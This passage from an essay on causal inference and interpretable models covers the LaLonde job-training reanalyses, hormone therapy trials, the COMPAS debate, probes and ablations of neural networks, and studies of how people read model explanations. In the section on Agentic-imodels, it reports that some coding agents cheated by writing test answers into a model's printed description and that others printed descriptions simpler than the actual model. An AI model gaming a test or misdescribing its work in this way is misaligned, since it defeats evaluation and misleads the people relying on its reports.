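| All recorded variables | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |
| None, but outcome is growth in earnings since 1975 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |

The choice of regression hardly matters with the experimental controls, but it changes the answer by thousands of dollars with the survey men. Even with every recorded variable included, a reader would conclude that training lowers earnings, although the standard errors are large ($896 and $484). The two survey estimates in the last row look more promising, but they fell to −$749 and $195 when LaLonde also held age fixed. Tests of how well the regressions fitted did little to help choose among them.

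The survey men were a poor comparison group. In 1975 they earned about $19,000 (PSID) and $14,000 (CPS) on average, while the men in the experiment earned about $3,000. Adjusting for this difference with a linear regression assumes that the relationship is linear across a range where the two groups overlap little.

LaLonde also ran what researchers now call a placebo test. He estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the true effect was zero. With age, schooling and race held fixed, the estimate was −$21 using the experimental controls, but −$7,624 and −$4,654 using the two groups of survey men. The test needs no experiment, so an economist with only the survey data for comparison could have seen the problem.

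### The reassessment

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much more accurate estimates of the same programme's effect. They kept only the men with known earnings for 1974 as well as 1975, which left 185 of the 297 trainees and raised the experimental benchmark to $1,794. They also estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded characteristics would be in the training group. When they compared trainees only with survey men who had similar scores, their estimates came close to the benchmark.

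Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with nine methods of adjustment, from linear regression to recent machine learning. With the CPS men, all nine gave a positive effect. After Imbens and Xu trimmed the data to trainees and survey men who resembled each other, the estimates clustered around that sample's benchmark of $1,911. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming, they were closer together but all negative, though their difference from the benchmark of $306 was within the margin of error.

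Further checks make the agreement for the CPS men less impressive. When Imbens and Xu ran the placebo test on 1975 earnings, which predate the training, every method estimated a large negative effect, with both surveys and even after trimming. The estimates for men with different characteristics were also far off. They ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the untrimmed CPS data, although the CPS average was about right. In LaLonde's original sample, which lacks earnings for 1974, most of the modern estimates were negative.

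Imbens and Xu conclude that when the groups are comparable, the choice of method matters little. The methods agree because they all estimate the same quantity, the difference in earnings between trainees and similar men in the survey. That difference equals the effect of training only if no unrecorded factor, such as perseverance, affects both who enters training and what they later earn. If such a factor is missing from the data, all the methods can give nearly the same wrong estimate.

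### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement between records and experiments in medicine concerns hormone therapy after menopause. By the 1990s, many studies had followed women who took hormones and women who did not. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of this research, in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had about a third less risk of coronary heart disease (relative risk 0.66, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). The Women's Health Initiative then ran a randomised trial with 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported that the rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher among women assigned to hormones than among the others (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.63).

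The observational studies and the trials may have disagreed because of ordinary confounding, such as better general health among women who chose hormones. Another possible reason was that they followed women at different stages of hormone use. According to *Point*, a paper on study design in epidemiology, the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period in which the trials found extra heart attacks.

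A hypothetical example shows how this can make a harmful drug look protective. Suppose that 1,000 women start taking hormones and 1,000 do not. In each group, 100 women have damaged arteries and a 10% risk of a heart attack each year, and the rest have no risk. Hormones raise the vulnerable women's risk to 40% in the first year and have no effect after that. In the first year, 40 users and 10 non-users have heart attacks. A study then recruits the women who have not had a heart attack. Among the 960 remaining users, 60 are vulnerable and 6 have a heart attack in the second year. Among the 990 remaining non-users, 90 are vulnerable and 9 have one. The risk ratio is (6/960) / (9/990), or about 0.69, even though hormones did not lower any woman's risk.

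Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, tested the explanation with the Women's Health Initiative's own observational study of 53,054 women, a third of whom were taking the combined hormones when it began. Adjusted only for age, the study's hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. After the researchers also adjusted for confounders and the time since each woman started hormones, the results of the two studies were fairly similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

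In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a series of trials. In each one, they followed eligible women who started hormones at that point and eligible women who didn't. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The intervals are wide, but the estimates are similar to the trial's. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in the length of follow-up and in the time since menopause could largely explain the original conflict.

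Study design can also exaggerate a harm. *Bias in Observational Studies*, on hormones and breast cancer, reanalysed the data from the randomised trial as if they came from an observational study. Starting the follow-up later and shortening it raised the hazard ratio from 1.10 to 1.27. Letting some women in the comparison group start taking hormones raised it to 1.48, and recording the length of use in retrospect raised it to 1.68.

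Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause. Whether hormones are safer for the heart when started sooner is a separate question. The idea that timing matters came from later subgroup analyses, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, still describes it as a hypothesis.

### When records have agreed with trials

Observational studies of hormones agreed with trials on some effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies published since 2000. Both kinds found more blood clots in the veins among hormone users, with a relative risk of 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies. Only the observational studies found fewer heart attacks, with a relative risk of 0.79. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so some of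 this disagreement may reflect a real difference in how hormones affected the two groups.

The reanalyses by Prentice and by Hernán came closest to the trial's result, and both relied on information about when each woman had started hormones. Drug safety researchers now often design their studies this way, following only new users from their first dose, a practice that *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* illustrates with hormone therapy. Both teams, however, already knew the trial's result when they chose their analyses. Their success shows that good records can reproduce a trial's result, but it is weaker evidence that analysts would have found the right answer without a trial.

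For the job-training data, the corresponding improvements were a longer history of earnings and a comparison group that resembled the trainees. These brought the CPS estimates close to the benchmark, but because the placebo test failed, an economist without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust them. Similarly, many modern methods came close to the experimental result for the women in the programme, but a placebo test on the number of children they had in 1975 failed.

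Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected Massachusetts players' later earnings from work. Winners of large and small prizes differed beforehand, perhaps because some had bought more tickets. But the researchers had each player's earnings for the six years before the win. Those earnings probably reflect most of what makes one person earn more than another, and they also allow a demanding placebo test, which the study passed. No experiment exists to confirm the result, but Imbens and Xu consider it credible.

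An analyst can include a start date or six years of past earnings in an ordinary linear regression, so using this information doesn't require giving up a readable model. A more sophisticated model cannot make up for missing information of this kind. In LaLonde's original sample, which lacked the extra year of earnings, modern machine learning methods also failed to match the experimental benchmark.

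## Compact models fitted to algorithms and neural networks

A computer program is easier to study than a patient or an economy, because anyone with access to it can change one input, run it again and see how the output changes. When researchers lack that access, or the program is too large to follow, they may fit a short, readable model to its inputs and outputs. The causal question is then whether the fitted model shows how the program works.

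### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to score, from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to public criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a logistic regression on 6,172 of these defendants that predicts who scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

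| Variable | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.48 |
| Under 25 | 1.31 |
| Over 45 | −1.36 |
| Each prior offence | 0.27 |
| Female | 0.22 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.31 |
| New offence within two years | 0.69 |

The regression also has terms for other racial groups and a constant of −1.53. From it, ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so he is only 26% more likely to get such a score if he is black.

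In its news story about this analysis, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race". But COMPAS does not use race as an input, as The Washington Post (2016) pointed out, so changing only the race on a defendant's file would not change the score. The coefficient of 0.48 must therefore have another source. It could come from inputs that are related to race and missing from ProPublica's data, such as the answers to questions about work and drug use, or from a mistake in the form of the regression.

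### How age can look like race

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues for the second possibility. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, so the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the score falls steadily with age, and the black defendants within a band are younger on average, the race coefficient will include part of the effect of age.

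Suppose, for example, that a program gives 8 points to everyone aged 25 to 34 and 4 points to everyone aged 35 to 45, and uses no other information. Suppose also that 70% of the black defendants aged 25 to 45 are under 35, but only 40% of the white defendants are. The black defendants then average 6.8 points and the white defendants 5.6. A regression that records age only as 25 to 45 will give race a coefficient of 1.2. Splitting that age band at 35 would reduce the coefficient to zero.

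Rudin and colleagues studied how COMPAS depends on age by looking at the lowest raw score at each age, before COMPAS converts it to the scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several measures of criminal history and circumstances. Only the two age terms can lower the score, so the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. If the guide is right, those scores should fall in a straight line as age rises, but they follow a curve. The general score drops by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. By this estimate, a man of 26 scores almost 0.8 points higher than an otherwise similar man of 44.

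Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. The typical error of a linear model fell from 0.573 to 0.562, and the errors of three machine-learning methods fell by similar amounts. They infer that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are held fixed.

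This inference is less secure than it looks, because a small gain in accuracy can go with a sizeable difference between groups. As a rough check, suppose that half of the defendants are black and that race is unrelated to the other variables. A gap of 0.22 points between black defendants and the rest would then be enough to reduce the error from 0.573 to 0.562. Among defendants under 33, an age difference of about four years corresponds to the same gap. The comparison also doesn't show how much of ProPublica's race coefficient came from the age bands. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data, the race coefficient was again large.

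They make a stronger case that an accurate model containing race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, since they could always find a model without race that was almost as accurate. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) turns this into a method by reporting the most and the least that any model in the Rashomon set, the whole set of good models, relies on a variable. This range protects an analyst from trusting a single arbitrary fit, but it describes only models that imitate COMPAS, and the real formula uses inputs that none of those models had.

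ProPublica's critics also made mistakes about what its regression contained, even though the regression was readable and all the data and code were public. In an earlier draft, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) described ProPublica as assuming a straight-line relationship with age, which they corrected to three age bands in the published version.

### The replies

Northpointe responded to the paper, and Rudin, Wang and Coker answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). According to the company, the equation in its guide was "clearly informal" and left out the transformations of the variables, which suggests that the critics were right about the curve. Northpointe also objected to the critics' tests of whether age still mattered once the curve was subtracted. The models without age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related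 to current age. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the critics had counted charges. When the critics switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the score, which they had called weak in the original paper, became somewhat clearer.

The two sides disagree about how many inputs COMPAS has. Rudin and colleagues had written that it is based on up to 137 variables. equivant had already said, in its *Official Response to Science Advances* about a different study, that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 are used to assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. These figures may be compatible, since one input can summarise many questions, but nobody outside the company can check.

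*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* goes further, concluding that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. But one of ProPublica's main findings doesn't depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. These percentages come from counting cases, so they hold whatever formula COMPAS uses. They aren't evidence that the formula uses race, because Rudin and colleagues found a similar disparity in a model based on age alone.

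### What access to the program would settle

An analyst with a copy of the program could settle most of this argument in an afternoon. They could change the age in a real defendant's file from 26 to 44, leave everything else the same and see how much the output changes. Doing the same with each answer about work, schooling or drugs would show how much each contributes to the gap between black and white defendants. Confounding would not matter, because the analyst sets the input and the output depends on nothing else.

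Equations fitted to COMPAS scores can misstate how the algorithm uses age when some of its inputs are missing. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. If young people tend to give riskier answers to those questions, a regression without those items will attribute the resulting difference in scores to age. Their own method avoids this problem by looking only at the lowest scores, but it relies on assumptions about who has those scores, and they acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify the result.

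Access also matters to individuals. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not get the decision changed, because he had no way to show that it had affected his score. Rerunning the program with the corrected answer would have settled this causal question about a single case. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic, but the people it scores do not have that access.

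Even the full formula would explain only the score. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the paper, notes that such scores inform decisions about people but don't determine them. A researcher would have to study judges to find out whether a higher score keeps someone in jail. The weight that COMPAS gives to employment also doesn't show whether finding someone a job prevents crime.

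### Five laws of gravity from one network

Researchers who train their own neural networks have full access to them and can choose a subject whose true laws they know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose the solar system. Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

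They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position. It had 109 million parameters and was extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. They then tested it as follows:

1. Train the network further on about 9,000 systems with one sun and one planet, so that it outputs the strength of the gravitational force between them.
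2. Collect its force predictions for 1,000 moments from other systems.
3. Use symbolic regression to find a short formula for those predictions in terms of the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new samples, five in all.

The true law is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The symbolic regression program, PySR, returned these formulas instead.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
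|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five leave out distance. To check that the procedure could work, Vafa and colleagues ran it on an "oracle", a simple method that is given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts the force by averaging the forces in the two most similar training examples. PySR found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

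The comparison is not quite even, because the oracle receives the masses as input and the network has to infer them. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, so it is almost impossible to infer from the planet's path around a heavy sun. To address this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from each test system, which left only the change in distance to infer. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. The formula this time was m₁/exp(r), which does weaken with distance but is still wrong.

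Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are poor evidence for this. All five samples came from one trained network, which computes a single function of the positions it receives, so five incompatible formulas can't all describe it correctly, and probably none does. PySR tends to fit complicated formulas to noise, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found when they gave it a constant, and here it could use only three variables to describe a network that receives a whole trajectory. The oracle shows that PySR would probably have found Newton's law if the predictions had followed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the network learned instead.

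In another experiment, they trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello until nearly all predicted moves were legal, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have retained just enough information about the board to predict moves.

### Ellipses or forces

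In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network, and report three changes that lead to a different result.

The first concerns coordinates, each of which Vafa and colleagues had cut into 7,000 bins, treating every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order (R² of about 0.86), so it could not reliably compute distances. They gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers.

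Plain numbers also caused trouble when the network predicted many steps ahead. It used its own predictions as input, so small errors grew until the planet's predicted path fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training to make the network less sensitive to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted better than those that used bins.

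The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. Under Newton's laws, if the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only two positions therefore needs a way to compute the acceleration, and the law of gravity gives it as a function of the current position. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

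Liu and colleagues looked for both strategies with linear probes, which are linear regressions fitted to predict a quantity, such as the force, from the network's internal activity.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both networks predict orbits well, but they encode different things. The network with the long context, which resembles Kepler's model, predicts better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore favor the Keplerian one.

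The difference should show up under intervention. Suppose a rocket pushes a planet onto a new orbit. Two positions later, the short-context network has all the data it needs to predict the planet's path, while most of the other network's context still comes from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that capture the mechanism will handle unfamiliar situations better.

Calling the short-context network Newtonian somewhat overstates what it learned, because every sun in these simulations has the same mass and the force depends on position alone. If the masses varied, as they did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to predict the third, because a heavier sun bends the path more. The network was not trained on heavier suns, so it has no basis for predicting their effect.

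The probes are also weaker evidence than an intervention would be. They show that the force can be read from the network's activity, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating that kind of finding as causal. Part of the result may be automatic, because rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as roughly a weighted sum of the network's two input positions and its output position. A linear probe might therefore find the acceleration in any accurate network that keeps its inputs. A direct test would be to alter the part of the activity that encodes the force and see whether the predicted position moves by the right amount.

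### Circuits in sparse networks

Researchers run tests of that kind on networks by ablation, removing a part or fixing its value and measuring what changes. This is laborious in an ordinary transformer because almost every part connects to almost every other. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all connection weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

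One of their tasks is to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. To find the circuit, they search for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task when every other part is fixed at its average value. In the small circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) carries the type to the end of the text.

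They then find that the circuit is sufficient, because it still picks the right mark when they freeze the rest of the network, and necessary, because the network fails when they delete only the circuit. They can also use a circuit to predict new mistakes. For nested brackets, the network estimates the depth by averaging over the text so far, so a long text should dilute the signal and cause errors, and it does.

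Each of these tests is an intervention in the sense of do(X = x). The experimenters set a neuron's value, the computer recalculates everything downstream, and no hidden common cause can confound the result. The results are still limited to the inputs tested. Deleting a part can understate its role if another part takes over, and freezing parts at their average values can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. More than one small circuit may also pass the same tests.

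Sparse networks also need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report early results on using a sparse network to explain an existing dense one.

Suppose, though, that the method worked perfectly, and someone used it on a small network trained on the weather records from the barometer example. It would find a circuit that runs from the mercury reading to the storm forecast, and the circuit would pass every test. Switching the mercury neuron on or off would change the forecast, so the neuron does cause the forecast within the network. But this changes only a number that represents the mercury. Finding out whether the mercury itself affects storms would take an experiment on the barometer.

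## Experiments on how people read interpretable models

Someone who correctly reads a formula that predicts storms from barometer readings may still try to prevent a storm by holding up the mercury. Few experiments have tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Most studies of readable models and explanations measure whether people can predict a model's output or whether they follow its advice. They don't measure what readers come to believe about causes in the world.

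### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions can skew lay users' causal intuitions. They recruited 93 people online and asked them to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 were told that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 were told this too, and also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Tešić and Hahn invented the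 system and its explanations.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with, for example, an office plant to have higher salaries, which is a prediction claim. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom get a plant to raise his salary, which makes sense only if plants affect salaries.

People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend action than people who saw only the prediction or people in the control group (p < 0.001). Seeing only the prediction made no significant difference (p = 0.74). The effect on recommendations was small (η² = 0.03, so the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation). It was clear for seven of the factors but not for education and job sector, which the control group already rated highly. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the explanations didn't significantly change how well people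 thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36).

Only the third group learned which way each factor moved the prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of the "if Tom had" wording. This matters for readable models because a positive regression coefficient gives the same information without the wording, and readers can turn it into a counterfactual about the prediction.

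### A warning about correlation

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn warned half of each group that a factor can be correlated with salary without causing it. In the warning, they also told people who saw explanations that the explanations, too, were about correlations. Those who got the warning read it on a separate page and were reminded of it before they answered.

The warning made people who saw explanations less willing to recommend action (p = 0.01). Their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction, but were still higher than those of people who had heard nothing about AI (p ≤ 0.002). This time the prediction alone also raised the ratings, and the warning did not significantly reduce that increase (p = 0.39).

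It also lowered the ratings for almost every factor, so it may have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell a cause of high salaries from a consequence, such as renting a penthouse.

### House prices with the coefficients on show

The largest experiments used an intrinsically interpretable model but did not include questions about causes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight variables, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-variable version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for all typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

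In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 people estimated prices without a model. People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed their model's predictions best, so transparency improved their understanding of the calculation. But their own estimates followed its predictions no more closely than those of people with the opaque eight-variable model (p = 0.5). They reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment, which used lower prices. People with any version of the model estimated typical prices better than people without one, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

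The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, though less consistent for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without the coefficients gave more sensible prices even though they understood the model less well, having wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout.

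Two changes to the procedure removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no message, but made no significant difference if they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the details of the apartment. They had also suspected that people stuck too closely to their own guesses of the model's prediction, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment didn't ask for them.

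Transparency did help the researchers, who saw that the model put a very high value on bathrooms and used this to choose apartments it would misprice. The doctors and computer scientists who found the asthma term were also examining a model for faults, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

Nobody asked the participants whether installing a bathroom would add $350,000 to the price. The eight-variable model would have been an even better test, because it gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient to account for correlations with bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader who interpreted that coefficient causally would expect removing a room to raise the price.

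### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Professional training does not prevent misreading. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists each study a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, and five used SHAP, a method that divides credit for each prediction among the inputs, to explain a model built from boosted trees.

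The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants showed suspicion. One who used the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant had read the curve correctly, but the spike came from the altered records. The data also included education twice, which made each version look less important, and three participants noticed this. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

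A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. Those with the additive model read the charts more accurately, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. Some participants saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared most important. These charts made people doubt the underlying model, more so if they were using the additive model. This is good evidence that additive models are easier to read than SHAP explanations, although some of the researchers had helped develop the additive-model software.

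But only 1.9% of people in the survey could accurately explain the score on the charts for single variables, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. About two thirds considered the model ready to use, and neither the tool nor the rearranged names significantly affected these ratings. Participants with more machine-learning experience tended to read the charts better and to be more reluctant to use the model.

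Kaur and colleagues did not measure causal beliefs, but some participants gave causal explanations in their comments. One who saw normal SHAP charts approved of the higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Another who saw charts with rearranged names concluded that they made "actual sense". People who can invent a reason for almost any pattern are unlikely to catch a biased coefficient by asking whether it is plausible.

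Published research has similar problems. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business papers that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and classifies the interpretations in 42.5% of them as problematic. One of its examples recommends choosing variables with positive average SHAP values on the grounds that they have positive effects on the outcome. The 42.5% figure covers unsupported conclusions about the data in general, so the share of papers with causal errors may be lower.

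*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further examples from applied papers, including the claim that raising a variable by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. That claim is wrong even for a simple linear model. If a variable has a coefficient of 2 and someone's value is 3 above average, SHAP typically gives it a score of 6, but raising it by one unit changes the prediction by 2, as a reader of the regression itself would see from the coefficient.

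### Correcting a misreading

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied why such mistakes persist by interviewing nine people without machine-learning training about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same. Participants read the direction of the curve correctly. But all nine used its shape to judge how important the input was to the current score, which the curve does not show, and assumed that the same curve would apply to other applicants.

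That last, natural assumption can be false for a neural network, but it is true for some readable models, such as additive models without interaction terms. In these models, each variable's curve has the same shape for everyone, at least on the scale on which the model adds its terms.

Showing participants the right explanation alongside the wrong one did not reliably help, and some took any apparent agreement between the two as confirmation of their mistake. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations didn't reliably help either. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people why the explanation they had couldn't answer their question before giving them one that could. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. These were conclusions about the model, so the study doesn't show whether it would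 also correct a false belief about the world.

This correction and the message about unusual apartments are both more specific than a general warning about correlation, but both required someone to identify the problem first. A chatbot's designers can list in advance what each kind of chart leaves out, but not which confounders are missing from a hospital's records.

Other recent studies suggest that people can read additive models after some instruction. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, learned to read a model whose curve for one variable can depend on another, and they answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. In Rosenberger's *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), 108 people used additive models with or without personalised settings, and both groups reported a strong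 understanding. Self-reports are weaker evidence than correct answers. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, more confident people tended to read the charts more accurately, but the correlation was only moderate (r = 0.49).

### Language models as readers

AI agents that analyse data may soon do much of this reading. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o the printed form of a fitted model and asked, for example, what the model would predict for certain inputs. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression, 17% for an opaque neural network, and only 49% for an additive model built from boosted trees. Such additive models print as long tables, so a form that suits people looking at curves may not suit a language model reading text. GPT-4o is old, and current language models may do better.

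Singh and colleagues then had coding agents invent models that predicted well and were easy for a language model to read. The pass rate rose to as much as 80%. Some of the agents cheated by writing answers to the test questions into the model's printed description. Others made the description simpler than the model. For example, one design prints a single slope for each variable but computes its predictions with a more complicated function. Someone reading that description sees only a summary of the model, and so loses the main advantage of an intrinsically interpretable model.

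With the new models, four data-analysis agents scored 8% to 73% higher on a benchmark that compares their work with analyses by human experts. The strongest agent gained the least. On a mortgage dataset, the printed coefficients helped agents report a small effect of gender, and one agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. Breiman objected to this kind of coefficient in the study of university salaries. The grades covered correctness, completeness and clarity, but did not separately measure whether an agent could tell a coefficient from a causal effect.

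### The missing experiment

| Study | What participants read | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tešić and Hahn | Explanations of an invented AI system | Beliefs about prediction and cause |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | A linear regression | Understanding of the model, reliance on it |
| Kaur and colleagues | An additive model, or explanations of boosted trees | Understanding of the charts, willingness to use the model |
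| Xuan and colleagues | Explanations of a neural network | Understanding of the explanations |
| Singh and colleagues | Printed models, read by language models | Understanding of the model, quality of data analysis |

None of these studies measured what people believed about causes after reading an intrinsically interpretable model. Researchers could give everyone the same forecasts, show only some people the formula, and ask what would happen to the outcome if someone changed one of the inputs. The variables would need to be unfamiliar, since most people already know, for example, that barometers don't cause storms. Some of the inputs should be real causes, to test whether a warning helps people tell causes from other predictors or makes them doubt everything.

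A short online task is a poor guide to behaviour at work. Tešić and Hahn's participants spent about eight minutes on the task and earned less than £1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, so bad estimates didn't reduce their pay. A doctor has more knowledge, more time to learn a model's faults and colleagues to consult, all of which might prevent mistaken causal conclusions. But a doctor may also be busy, and may trust a model more after months of accurate predictions. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show which of these influences would be stronger.

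## Readable models as tools for overseeing AI

Several proposals for making AI safer depend on a model that people can read and check. Some need only an accurate account of how a program reached its decision. Others need the model to predict what an AI system's actions will cause, and a readable model can still get those predictions wrong.

### From checking decisions to proving safety

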